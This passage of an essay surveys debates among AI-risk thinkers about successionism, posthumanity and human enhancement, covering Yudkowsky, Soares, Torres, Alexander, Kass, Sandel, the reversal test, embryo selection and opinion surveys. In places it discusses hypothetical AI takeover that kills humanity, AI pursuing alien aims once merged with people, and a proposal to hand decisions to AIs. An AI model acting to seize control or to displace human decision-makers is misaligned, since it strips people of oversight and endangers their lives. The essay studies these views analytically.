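He then wonders whether having ordinary human children would be ethical once people could have "transhuman" ones. He sees a case for letting an existing adult choose eternal youth without brain upgrades. But he compares deliberately having an unenhanced child to having "a very crippled child" when one could have had a child without the disability. He adds that he has friends "who disagree with me so much about this point", a remark Truthdig also omits.

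Yudkowsky's line about clearing the Earth comes just after he describes a happy future of "beings of light" living in computers powered by the Sun, "if we haven't taken the sun apart yet". He says people might be sentimental enough to "clear all the humans off the Earth" and keep the planet as a park. They might even maintain the Sun so that the park outlasts its natural life. He is contrasting a preserved Earth with one that posthumans have used for materials. He doesn't say where the humans would go, but nothing in the passage suggests killing them. Torres has elsewhere paraphrased the line as wiping humans off the Earth, which sounds far more violent.

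Yudkowsky ends by saying that this was always the point for everyone who had been in the field a long time, then adds, "Maybe not literally everyone, but like, the whole old crew." Torres takes him to mean the whole AI safety camp, which is a broader group.

The full passage is less harsh than the extracts, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. Yudkowsky does doubt that there should be new generations of ordinary people. His comparison is also some evidence for the Pope's prediction that wanting to surpass humanity would make some lives seem less worthy. But people who choose eternal youth don't die of old age, so even if they stopped having children, our species might continue for as long as some of them still preferred to be human.

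The other two remarks are from different conversations. Yudkowsky debated the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram on the podcast MLST. The episode has a chapter on "species succession", followed by one on consciousness and preserving value. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as telling Wolfram that he didn't mind being replaced by a better organism but was "concerned that the organism won't be better", which a successionist like Faggella could also say.

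Torres also quotes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Faggella, who interviewed him in January 2025 for The Trajectory's *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. As Torres quotes him, Yudkowsky would accept "sacrificing all of humanity" if it were "the only way, and a reliable way" to get superintelligences that cared about each other, were aware of the world and had fun, but he added that this isn't the trade-off we face.

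This is Torres's best evidence because, on the most natural reading, Yudkowsky would have given up humanity for such beings even though the alternative was for humanity to go on without them. The survival of existing people matters to him, but some other good could outweigh it.

Even so, a reluctant answer to a hypothetical question isn't a plan. Somebody might agree that it would be right to sacrifice one innocent person to save a million, and spend a career preventing anyone from having to make that choice. Yudkowsky's actual proposal is to stop building superintelligence, partly because he thinks the sacrifice would achieve nothing.

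All of these remarks are also Yudkowsky's. Torres attributes the attitude to Soares as well, but the evidence about Soares is different and weaker.

### A gallery with someone in it

Soares wrote *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* for people who ask why AI should have our values instead of its own. He shares their openness to strange minds and compares the difference one could make to the difference between an empty art gallery and one where somebody is enjoying the pictures.

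He disagrees with successionists about whether they will get such a mind. We may be fond of an ant queen and hope she gets what she wants, but that doesn't make her fond of us. Likewise, he expects that superintelligence built by present methods won't be such a mind, however willing we are to welcome it.

Soares's argument is a good reply to people who assume that anything intelligent enough to replace us will be worth having, but it doesn't answer Torres, who wants humans in the gallery. Soares doesn't say in that essay that any of the gallery's visitors must ever have been human.

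Christiano thought Soares was too sure of the outcome. Humans care slightly about the wishes of creatures that are powerless against them, and he saw no good reason to be confident that AI would not care at all about ours. An AI that cared very little might still spare us if doing so took few resources. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and he wanted to avoid a takeover.

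The discussion also revealed a disagreement about values. One commenter expected that, after enough reflection, he would not favor beings that happened to be alive in 2022 over more appealing beings that could exist instead. Christiano doubted that most people would ever reach that view.

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, asks which successors to humanity he could accept. He begins with two stories. In the optimistic one, AIs are like smarter people, with hopes, political squabbles and monuments to the great robots of the past. Some humans merge with them, and the rest stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer robot lovers to real relationships. In the pessimistic one, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips.

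Alexander expects something between the two by default. He would want the AIs to be conscious, to be separate individuals rather than one hive mind, and to care about things like art and philosophy before he called the result "basically fine". None of these is guaranteed. A machine built for one purpose might study physics because it is useful, but not care about music.

He doesn't expect us to escape the problem by merging with AI. Surgeons could implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants them to, and connecting a brain to an AI would be much harder. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of humans and computers could beat computers alone, but now the human adds nothing. He thinks that by the time anyone can merge a person with an AI, merging will no longer help.

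Alexander then supposes that the successors meet every condition. In his example, an alien fleet is coming to kill us and take the Earth. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and they are more advanced than we are. He bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back. He doesn't think this is prejudice, any more than it was racist of Native Americans to resist English colonists who wanted to wipe them out. In his view, people have rights to life, liberty and property, whatever the merits of their attackers.

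The example is effective because it gives us a reason to resist even if we accept the successionists' premise. But it only counts against replacement by force. In Alexander's optimistic story, humans may die out without anyone violating their rights. Unlike Torres, he seems able to accept that outcome.

### Risk thinkers outside the transhumanist circle

People can worry about AI for reasons unrelated to transhumanism and still accept that another form of intelligence may succeed humanity. Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, has warned about catastrophic risks for decades. The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside* presents his belief that humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new, designed form of intelligence. The title implies that this intelligence must be conscious and that people would choose to give way rather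 than be forced out.

*Why I am not a successionist* rejects even a gentle replacement by a good AI, but accepts descendants who differ greatly from us. It treats our evolution from apes as an acceptable change of this kind. It would object if chimpanzees had raised llamas for meat, and the llamas had become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and taken over the planet. On this view, the objection depends on whether the successors are our descendants, and some posthumans would be. The essay also complains that many people in AI safety would prefer a sufficiently good AI successor, though it presents this as an impression, without a count.

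### Four routes to a posthuman world

Suppose that in 2300 the solar system is full of conscious digital minds leading rich lives. There are several ways this could have come about:

- Killing: an AI killed everyone, and its successors became these minds.
- Uploading: over a century, every living person freely chose to become one of them.
- Dwindling: most people chose to become posthuman. The few who stayed biological had few children, and the last of them has died.
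- Coexistence: people who wanted to stay biological still live on Earth, beside far more powerful posthumans.

The table compares Torres, Yudkowsky, Aguirre (who wants to keep the future human), and a successionist who thinks only the quality of the minds matters. Nobody has judged these exact cases, so "stated" means that the verdict follows closely from something the person has said.

| Route | Torres | Yudkowsky | Successionist | Aguirre |
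|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Killing** | Rejects (stated) | Rejects, unless it were the only reliable way to get such minds (stated) | Accepts, perhaps with regret (inferred) | Rejects (stated) |
| **Uploading** | Rejects, because our species ends (inferred) | Accepts (inferred) | Accepts (inferred) | Might accept after long preparation and a shared decision (inferred) |
| **Dwindling** | Rejects (inferred) | Accepts (inferred) | Accepts (inferred) | Uneasy, depending on how free the choices were (inferred) |
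| **Coexistence** | Rejects, expecting posthumans to push humans aside (stated) | Accepts if they treat humans well (inferred) | Accepts if humans don't hold the others back (inferred) | Accepts only if humans still govern themselves (inferred) |

In the first three cases, our species dies out but leaves successors, so all three are terminal extinctions and none is final. But only one involves murder, with an AI killing eight billion people. We can therefore learn little about what a person would be willing to do from a term that covers all three.

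The killing case in the table also includes the assumption that the AI leaves rich lives behind, whereas Yudkowsky expects the deaths without any such lives to follow. A successionist who came to agree with him would have the same reason to support a halt.

Uploading looks harmless if the person survives it. But if an upload is only a copy, everyone has died expecting to live, and the copies have no way of knowing it. Hoel would object even if people survived, unless the digital minds could still appreciate Shakespeare.

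The dwindling case separates Torres from the others most clearly. Languages sometimes die in a similar way. Each family has good reasons to raise its children in a more widely spoken language, and when the last speaker of the old one dies, something valuable is lost although nobody did anything wrong. Torres wants us to value our species as "an end in itself", and can therefore call its disappearance a loss even if every individual was content. But it is hard to say what anyone should have done about it, since preventing it would mean forbidding some people to change themselves or pressing others to have children.

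Torres could reply that the choices wouldn't really be free. If employers preferred enhanced workers, as Allen fears, people might give up being human to keep a job. That is a serious objection, though laws protecting people who refused enhancement would address much of it.

Coexistence depends heavily on who is in charge. Yudkowsky could accept kind superintelligences that looked after people, while Aguirre would object that the future no longer belonged to us. Forethought has published an argument from within the AI-risk field that goes further, calling for decisions to be deliberately handed to AIs that are good at philosophical reflection, because they would be more likely to avoid moral disasters. Its response to the worry that this would disenfranchise humans is that carrying on without a handover would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously. Aguirre could grant that the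 AIs would decide better and still refuse.

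## Does a case against AGI also count against enhancing people?

It depends on why a person opposes AGI. Someone who fears losing control to a machine with inhuman aims has little reason to object to a gene that improves memory. Someone who fears that AGI would push people out of work, give a few owners too much power or make human effort pointless may have to object to enhancement too, because enhanced people could have the same effects. Some opponents of AGI want smarter humans as protection against it.

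| Reason to oppose AGI | Genetic enhancement | Brain implants | Uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People lose control to a mind with alien aims** | Hardly applies | Applies only if software in the implant steers the wearer | Applies if uploads rewrite their own minds |
| **A mistake would be irreversible** | Partly: children inherit the changes, but society can stop | Weak if a surgeon can remove the implant | Strong for the person, if copying destroys the brain |
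| **Competition squeezes people out** | Applies, mostly between parents | Applies, mostly between workers | Applies most strongly, since uploads could copy themselves |
| **A few people gain too much power** | Applies if only the rich can pay | Applies, above all to whoever controls the software | Applies to whoever owns the computers |
| **Human life loses its meaning** | Applies if unengineered talent matters | Applies if unaided effort matters | Applies if having a body matters |

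### Which reasons carry over

According to Hiscott's (2025) *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the central prediction of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is that people will, by default, lose control of superhuman AI. The prediction depends on companies training these systems to perform well without being able to specify what goals they will have. By contrast, a girl whose parents chose her embryo for its intelligence would still have a human brain, human emotions and a childhood. She might turn out selfish, but the people around her would be familiar with that kind of selfishness.

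Uploading is harder to classify. An uploaded person would start with human aims, but could think much faster, copy themselves and edit their own mind. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) discusses people who want to create, or turn themselves into, a being able to take over the planet. Bostrom thinks the creator must ensure that the being has "humane inclinations", whether it began as a person or as a program. So the argument from loss of control also applies to extreme enhancement, where the enhanced being is as powerful as a superintelligence.

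The argument from irreversibility weakens in much the same way when applied to enhancing people. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky expects that people could align superintelligence with unlimited time and retries, but the first serious failure would leave nobody to try again. A faulty gene edit could ruin the lives of the first fifty children who received it, which would be a terrible wrong to them, but doctors could see the harm and stop.

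The argument about competition applies much better to enhancement. In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) asks about enhanced people, "If some move ahead, can anyone afford not to follow?" Workers could ask the same about colleagues who hand their jobs to AI. How much this competition matters depends on the trait being enhanced. The political philosopher Michael Sandel describes parents who give healthy sons growth hormone. If every boy gains three inches, none gains an advantage over his classmates, and the parents have spent a lot of money for nothing. Intelligence is partly like height, because cleverer applicants would still compete for a limited number of places at Oxford. But if everyone were cleverer, people might also cure more diseases, which would benefit even those who had gained no advantage over others.

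The fear of concentrated power also applies to enhancing people. The bioethicist George Annas and two colleagues wanted the law to treat human cloning and inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity. They predicted that posthumans would see ordinary humans as "fit for slavery or slaughter", or that ordinary humans would strike first. Bostrom replied that the tallest 90% of people could already gang up on the shortest 10% but don't. He also expected a continuum of differently enhanced people rather than two species.

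His comparison is reassuring about small differences. Tall people would gain almost nothing by uniting against short people, and they couldn't easily win, since height is little use in a modern war. But the comparison doesn't hold for a group that could design better weapons than everyone else. Bill Joy's worry about unequal species is therefore most serious when the differences are large enough that the argument from loss of control also starts to apply.

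### The bioconservative case

Leon Kass, who later chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, made his best-known argument about cloning just after scientists announced Dolly the sheep, when people were calling the idea of cloned humans grotesque. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) admits that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them. But he thinks repugnance sometimes expresses wisdom that we can't fully put into words. He writes that nobody can give an argument adequate to the horror of incest between father and daughter, and that this is no reason to doubt the horror. He puts the burden of proof on people who want to dismiss widespread revulsion.

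Kass goes on to argue that cloning would confuse the child's identity, turn having children into a kind of manufacture, and give parents despotic control over what their children are. The last two objections, as he says, apply to any genetic design of children. In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, a later essay on enhancement itself, he calls the pursuit of "perfection" in body and mind the deepest source of public anxiety about biotechnology.

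The reasons are more useful than the repugnance, because if some disgust is wise and some is prejudice, we need reasons to tell them apart. The repugnance also doesn't transfer easily to AI. Millions of people talk to chatbots without shuddering, and many of them might shudder at a cloned child. Kass's complaint about manufacture doesn't transfer either, because a machine is supposed to be manufactured.

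Fukuyama, a political scientist who served on Kass's council, bases his objection on equality. Democracies fought for centuries over who counts as fully human, and eventually "drew a red line" around every human being. He thinks equal rights depend on the belief that we share an essence that matters more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. Transhumanists want to modify that essence, and he asks what rights enhanced people would claim over those left behind. He also warns that our good traits are closely connected to our bad ones, writing that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love.

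In *Transhumanism*, a reply to Fukuyama's essay of the same main title, Bostrom (2004) denies that a being needs the human essence to have value. He argues that we already think the welfare of some animals matters, and that we would not think a conscious visitor from space worthless. In his paper on dignity, he adds that Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people without taking it from anyone else, and could extend it again to posthumans.

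This is a good answer to the fear that dignity will run out, but a weaker one to Fukuyama's concern about the people left behind. Women won the vote partly by showing that the supposed differences in ability were false or irrelevant. If the enhanced really were far better at governing, some of them would make the bad argument that this entitled them to more power. Equality before the law would then need a defence that doesn't depend on ability, and Fukuyama's idea of a human essence is one attempt to provide it.

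His point about linked traits also applies to some enhancements more than others. It is a strong reason not to remove jealousy or aggression from human nature, but it gives little reason not to improve memory, unless someone can identify a good trait that depends on forgetting.

Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, finds most of the usual objections inadequate. Designed children would not be less free, because nobody chooses their own genes anyway. Unfairness would not be decisive either, since governments could subsidise enhancements for the poor. What troubles him is the "drive to mastery" behind enhancement, which destroys our sense that talents and children are gifts. Parents who can't choose their child's traits learn an "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he takes from the theologian William F. May. He thinks we would lose three things along with this attitude:

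- Humility, because we would see our abilities as our own achievement.
- Relief from responsibility, because a coach could blame a basketball player for being too short.
- Solidarity, because lucky people share with unlucky ones partly out of a sense that their own success was luck.

Sandel's argument about solidarity is the most concrete. He compares solidarity to insurance, which works because healthy people don't know that they will stay healthy. But children whose parents couldn't afford enhancement would still be unlucky, and enhanced children would have done nothing to earn their advantage. People might forget this, as rich heirs sometimes do, but that is a reason to remind them, not clearly a reason to ban enhancement.

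Sandel also condemns parents who push their children through endless tutoring and sport, so his target is wider than biotechnology. His phrase "drive to mastery" fits the ambition to build AGI reasonably well. But openness to the unbidden, which may be a virtue in a parent, would be disastrous in an engineer about to switch on a superintelligence. Alignment researchers want mastery over what they make, and someone can agree with Sandel about children and still fund alignment research.

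The environmental writer Bill McKibben comes closest to a single case against both. His book *Enough* (2003) treats the genetic engineering of children and the building of intelligent machines as one threat to a meaningful human life, and argues that people in rich countries have already reached a good place to stop. He accepts gene therapy for the sick but objects to designing children, who could never be sure that a talent or even a mood was their own, and who would be out of date once other parents bought newer improvements for their children. McKibben, a keen runner, thinks a race means something because the runner struggles against a limit.

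Machines that outdo us make our work less needed. Enhancement raises a different worry, because if a runner has engineered muscles, it is less clear that the achievement is the runner's own. People still run marathons even though cars are faster, because a car doesn't change who is running. Similarly, a novelist might be devastated that a machine writes better novels and see nothing wrong with a pill that helps concentration. To oppose both technologies for the same reason, a person has to believe that meaning depends on human limits in general. Many people do believe something like this, and the Pope's encyclical makes a related claim about compassion, but the fear of extinction isn't a reason to believe it.

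### The reversal test

Bostrom suspected that much opposition to enhancement was simply a preference for what we already have. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) call this status quo bias and cite experiments that seem to show it. In one, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and let them swap, and about 90% kept what they had. In another, Californian electricity customers mostly preferred their current mix of price and reliability, whether their service was reliable or unreliable.

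They test for the bias by asking about a change in the opposite direction. Suppose a safe treatment would raise everyone's IQ by 10 points, and a critic says the overall effect would be bad. Would it then be good to *lower* everyone's IQ by 10 points? Hardly anyone thinks so. The critic must therefore believe that the present average of 100 is better than both 90 and 110 (on today's scale), and should explain why we happen to be at the best level.

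A simple model shows how large the coincidence would be. Suppose society goes best at some average IQ, *p*, and goes worse the further the average is from *p* in either direction. Then 100 beats both 90 and 110 only if

95 < *p* < 105.

If *p* is equally likely to be anywhere from 70 to 170, the chance of that is 10%. The range is only an example, but any wide range gives a similar result.

Critics can still pass the test if they have a good explanation, and Bostrom and Ord consider four. Evolution might have produced the best level of intelligence, but it selected for reproducing on the savanna rather than for happiness or modern tasks such as understanding tax law. The change might be expensive, but society would pay for it once and benefit permanently. It might be risky, but greater intelligence would also help people deal with pandemics and other dangers. And it might turn existing people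 into different people, but children also change as they grow up, and nobody thinks that is bad.

Their second version, the double reversal test, allows for all of these at once. Imagine that a poison in the water supply will lower everyone's IQ by 10 points, and that doctors can prevent the fall with a permanent treatment that adds 10. Surely we should take it. Years later the poison fades, and if we do nothing, the average will rise to 110. If we shouldn't put poison back into the water to stop the rise, Bostrom and Ord conclude, we should think 110 is better than 100, and there is a strong case for the treatment even without the poison.

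The test is effective against people who say that more intelligence would make the world worse and can't say why. It has several limits:

- Large changes. For a change of 40 points in the model above, *p* need only be between 80 and 120, and the chance that the present level beats both alternatives rises to 40%. Bostrom and Ord accept in a note that the verdict is less definite for very large changes, which are the ones that would make people posthuman.
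- Equality. Making an average person either better or worse off creates inequality, so for that person the status quo really is the most equal position. Bostrom and Ord concede this too.
- Objections to control. Sandel seems to think parents should have *less* influence over their children's traits than they have now. His view "may pass the Reversal Test", they write, because he does not defend the present level.
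- Attachment. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we can reasonably want to keep a valuable thing we have, even when we could exchange it for a better one. Parents don't swap their child for a cleverer one, and that isn't a mistake in reasoning. Torres's wish to value our species for its own sake is similar.

Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that Bostrom and Ord missed a further way to meet the burden of proof, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than they thought.

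An opponent of AGI can pass the same test fairly easily. If asked why AI should stop near its present level rather than get better or worse, Aguirre could answer that the danger begins at the threshold where a system can escape human control. He doesn't have to think the present level is ideal, and he wants better tools below that threshold. An opponent of modest enhancement would have to find a similar threshold between an IQ of 100 and one of 110, and it is hard to see what that would be.

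### Smarter people as a way out

Yudkowsky and Soares want enhancement *because* they fear AI. They think people are bad at telling a real solution to the alignment problem from an imaginary one, not that the problem is unsolvable. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, compares today's researchers to alchemists, who felt they understood how to make gold and were reliably wrong. Scientists usually learn that they are wrong when their attempts fail, but this would not work with superintelligence. A few scientists have needed much less correction. Einstein, for example, worked out general relativity mostly by thinking, decades before satellites' clocks confirmed it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein could notice their own rationalisations and expect to succeed only when they really would.

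Yudkowsky and Soares would rather have enhanced humans solve alignment than ask AI to do it, because humans come "pre-aligned", with the same emotions and basic social motives as the rest of us. This argument again relies on the distinction between alien and human aims. It is partly right, but the people running AI companies are also clever humans with ordinary motives, and Yudkowsky and Soares think those people are about to kill everyone. So the plan requires enhanced researchers to be much wiser as well as cleverer.

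In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt (2025), who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), applies the reversal test to this question. tsvibt argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. The first premise is doubtful for AI in particular, because a species not intelligent enough to build AGI would be in no danger from it.

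The blogger's other arguments are better. Making a good AI takes more understanding than making a disastrous one, so extra brainpower should help the careful side more. A world with millions of geniuses already curing cancer would have less reason to gamble on AGI. Smarter AI developers might recognise the danger and stop, though tsvibt admits that very intelligent people can deceive themselves. Tsvibt also accepts that a small group might capture the technology, and claims benefits from empowerment only if access is wide.

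How much smarter could people become? The method closest to use is embryo selection, in which a couple having IVF picks the embryo with the best genetic score. Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated in 2019 that this would add about 2.5 IQ points. In 2024 The Guardian reported that a company called Heliospect was telling customers to expect more than six. Carl Shulman and Bostrom had calculated in 2014 what a much better genetic test could achieve. They assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain would be

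1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points.

Picking the best of a hundred embryos would add only about 19 IQ points. Either gain might matter a good deal across a whole population, but neither would make a typical child as intelligent as Einstein. Shulman and Bostrom thought that repeated selection over several laboratory generations might add far more, but that would require growing eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, which no clinic can offer.

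Editing could in principle go further, because it isn't limited to the genes the parents have. Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated in *Nature* in 2025 that editing a small number of variants in an embryo could greatly lower its later risk of several common diseases. Intelligence is harder to change this way because it depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, and geneticists often can't tell which of several neighbouring variants is responsible for an effect.

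Any method that starts with embryos is also slow. A child conceived in early 2027 will turn 25 in 2052, decades after Amodei thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that enhancement can't outpace AI development. They propose shutting down frontier AI development first, then giving a large number of enhanced researchers years or decades to work. They say the plan's success is very uncertain and recommend pursuing other approaches too. Enhancing adults would be faster, but nobody has a treatment that makes a healthy adult much more intelligent.

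The ethical objections would remain even if the biology worked. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" and concede that a power grab is a reasonable worry. To reduce that risk, they would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. But if the team grew from selected embryos, nobody could check their altruism in advance. Kass and Sandel would also object to conceiving a child to solve somebody else's problem, because this treats the child as an instrument of other people's ambition. The parents could reduce the wrong by leaving the child free to choose another career, but the plan would lose a researcher if the child did so.

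Torres's review in Truthdig called the book a mask for eugenics and a hidden transhumanist agenda. The book's companion website argues openly for enhancement, so on this topic at least, the agenda isn't hidden. The site also says that readers can support a shutdown while rejecting enhancement, and that people can argue afterwards about whether to ban or subsidise it. Whether the eugenics charge is fair depends on how an enhancement programme would work. Giving a drug to volunteers would be very different from the policies eugenics is known for, but having officials choose embryos for the good of the world would be much closer to them.

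### Merging with AI

Musk's plan to connect people to AI avoids waiting for a new generation to grow up. But Scott Alexander's chess example counts against it, because the human partner soon adds nothing to the computer's play. Implants that let paralysed people type are also far from letting anyone follow a superintelligence's reasoning.

Merging doesn't remove the need for alignment either. If the machine does most of the thinking, the pair will act on the machine's aims unless those aims agree with the person's. If they do agree, somebody has already solved alignment and the implant wasn't necessary for safety; otherwise, the person has given a dangerous system direct access to their brain. Merging is therefore very different from the plan to enhance researchers, who would have more time and ability to solve alignment before anyone built the machine.

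Commercial success could also make the strategy unethical. It improves safety only if nearly everyone takes part, so Allen's fear that people will have to accept implants to keep their jobs applies to it. A transhumanist who believes that people should be free to change themselves has as much reason as Allen to object to that pressure.

### Which combinations hold together

A person can combine views on AGI and enhancement in several ways, but some combinations need more support than others.

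- Opposing AGI because of alien aims while supporting modest enhancement is consistent as it stands.
- Opposing AGI because of competition or concentrated power while supporting enhancement needs the further premise that laws or subsidies can keep enhancement fair. The supporter must also explain why similar measures wouldn't work for AGI. One possible answer is that enhanced people would be fewer, slower and easier to govern than machines.
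- Opposing both is consistent, but fear of extinction supports only half of it. The other half needs a premise about equality, giftedness or the value of human limits, such as those that Fukuyama, Sandel and McKibben provide.
- Opposing enhancement while welcoming AGI is consistent for someone who thinks people can keep AGI as a tool. A person who opposes enhancement because it would leave ordinary people behind would also have to show that AGI wouldn't do the same.
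- Supporting enhancement as a route to safe superintelligence needs two predictions: that AI development will stop for long enough, and that the people it produces will use their abilities well.

Aguirre's list of technologies allows for intermediate positions that these combinations leave out. His case against AGI doesn't require him to treat life extension and mind uploading alike.

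## How common is the wish for posthumanity among people who warn about AI?

Nobody knows how common the wish is, because no published survey has directly measured it among AI-risk thinkers. No study seems to compare people's worry about AI with their attitude to human enhancement, either. Surveys of related groups give some clues, but they cover other subjects, such as freezing the dead or the chance that AI will kill everyone.

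Estimates of how common transhumanism is in Silicon Valley vary widely. Torres writes that nearly everyone there is a transhumanist, and that the view is so ordinary that many people don't bother to use the name. A commenter on Torres's post, using the same definition, guessed that transhumanists made up 5 to 10% of adults in Silicon Valley and fewer than 20% of people who work for technology companies. Neither estimate was based on a count.

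In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius (2023) asked Torres how many of Silicon Valley's owners and programmers really held TESCREAL beliefs. Sirius, who once edited a transhumanist magazine, expected most of them to lean towards transhumanism but not to care about trillions of future people. Torres agreed that many wouldn't use the word "transhumanism", but had a "strong suspicion" that they shared the outlook. Torres suggested asking them whether they would support re-engineering the human organism. That question would identify believers who avoid the label, but someone who only wants gene therapy for an inherited disease might also say yes.

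Even an exact figure for Silicon Valley wouldn't show how common the wish for posthumanity is among people who warn about AI. Many people there build AI without fearing it, and the Pope, Joe Allen and most people who sign petitions against superintelligence have no connection to Silicon Valley.

### Gene editing and frozen bodies

LessWrong readers have answered more questions about these subjects than anyone else close to the AI-risk field. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* covers a survey of these readers and of people who had moved on to related sites. When asked "Would you ever consider having your child genetically modified for any reason?", 1,552 of the 1,618 people who answered (96%) said yes.

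People could answer yes without supporting enhancement, because "any reason" includes saving a child from a fatal disease. Erik Hoel wants humans to stay human forever, but he would allow gene editing for genetic diseases, so he could answer yes.

The American public was much less keen on a narrower proposal. Pew Research Center surveyed 4,726 people in March 2016 and found that 48% would want gene editing for their own baby to lower its lifetime risk of disease (*Human Enhancement Survey Topline*, 2016). Some of the gap between 48% and 96% must come from the wording, since it is easier to "consider" something for any reason than to want it for one particular reason. But the gap is so large that LessWrong readers were probably more open to changing their children's genes than other people were.

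Few LessWrong readers have arranged to be frozen when they die. In LessWrong's 2023 survey, only 24 of the 526 people who answered the question about cryonics (just under 5%) had signed up or were finishing the paperwork. However, the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* notes that two founders of the community, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, publicly advocate cryonics. The share is much higher at an imaginary Silicon Valley party that Torres describes, where about half the guests, who are based on real people, have made such arrangements.

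Counting only those who had signed up understates interest, however. Another 153 people in 2023 said they wanted to sign up but hadn't got round to it or couldn't where they lived. So about a third of those who answered had signed up or wanted to, while 29% did not want to. Most of the others were still considering it.

Wanting to be frozen is still a poor measure of wanting to be posthuman. Some people might hope to wake up cured and live another ordinary human life, and others might want a posthuman future but doubt that freezing would get them there. *Cryonics p(success) estimates*, an analysis of the 2023 answers, reports that even people who had signed up gave a median chance of only 17.5% that it would work, while those who kept putting it off gave 30%.

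Expecting powerful AI soon can also make cryonics less attractive. In the discussion of *Cryonics support is a cached thought?*, someone reran a cost-benefit calculation on the assumption that medicine would begin to outpace ageing in 2030. The costs of signing up then exceeded the benefits at every age, because few people would die in time to need it. If AI kills everyone instead, nobody will be left to revive the frozen. An AI-risk thinker who wants to live for a thousand years could therefore have good reasons not to sign up.

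Scott Alexander's readers are a larger group that overlaps with LessWrong. The *ACX 2021 survey* asked them about cryonics to find out why people hesitate over it, but warned that the results were biased towards people who read the blog and chose to fill in a questionnaire about it. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) covers a general survey with 5,975 respondents, but the answers Alexander picked out concern topics such as Donald Trump, long Covid and architecture.

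Outsiders can easily misjudge AI-risk thinkers by reading the most prolific of them, just as Alexander misjudged his own readers by listening to the ones who comment. He had expected his readers to want harsh punishments because the comments under his articles on crime are full of people demanding them, but 86% of those who took the survey wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter.

None of these samples consists of AI-risk thinkers. In 2023 only about 16% of the LessWrong readers who gave a field worked in AI or studied it, and people who read a forum don't necessarily warn the public. The surveys are also older than much of today's movement, including Humans First, which did not exist until January 2026.

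### Surveys of researchers and safety leaders

AI researchers have mostly answered questions about what they expect to happen, and we can infer little from their answers about what they want. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. One question was about the risk of human extinction. Two researchers who think extinction is likely could give the same probability even if one dreads it and the other, like some successionists, accepts it.

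Emerj's *After the Singularity, Will Humans Matter?* comes closer to the subject. It surveyed 32 AI researchers with doctorates about what role humans would play once machines had surpassed them. About 63% expected humans to keep some role, 33% thought they might or might not, and only one researcher was sure that humans would become irrelevant.

The 63% who thought humans would still matter included people who expected some of those humans to be posthuman. One researcher whom Emerj quotes among the optimists expected uploaded people to be as important as any other non-biological beings, and another expected humans "enhanced and unenhanced, virtual and in physical appearance". The respondents were also making predictions, and somebody can predict a future full of uploads while disliking it, so the 63% doesn't show how many wanted humanity to stay human.

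In *Superintelligence survey*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) invited the public to answer questions that accompanied his book *Life 3.0*, and 14,866 people had done so by the time he posted the answers. He asked whether they wanted superintelligence, whether they wanted life to spread into the cosmos, and which of 12 future societies they preferred. But wanting superintelligence doesn't imply wanting to become posthuman. Someone could welcome a superintelligent adviser and refuse every implant, which would be the reverse of Aguirre's position. The respondents were also volunteers who had come across the book or the website, so they don't represent the public or the people who warn about AI.

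The only estimate of how common successionism is comes from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley. He thinks about 5% of AI professionals believe that AI will be fitter for survival and that we should therefore accept extinction, and about 10% believe that AI would be morally superior and the universe better off if it replaced us. If nobody holds both views, 85% hold neither. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) cites these figures as evidence of a danger inside AI companies, where it says many influential employees lean towards utilitarianism. It concedes that perhaps none of the influential people it names would endorse human extinction.

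Critch's figures cover people who work on AI, but some of the strongest opponents of replacing humans with AI are people who warn about it. The essay, for example, argues that AI could soon be able to cause human extinction and that governments should keep successionists from guiding its development.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers the most relevant group to have been surveyed, but its published questions don't include one about posthumanity. In February 2026 the organisers of a small meeting on existential risk surveyed the people due to attend, and 59 let them publish their answers. The main question was, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%, so these respondents clearly take the danger seriously.

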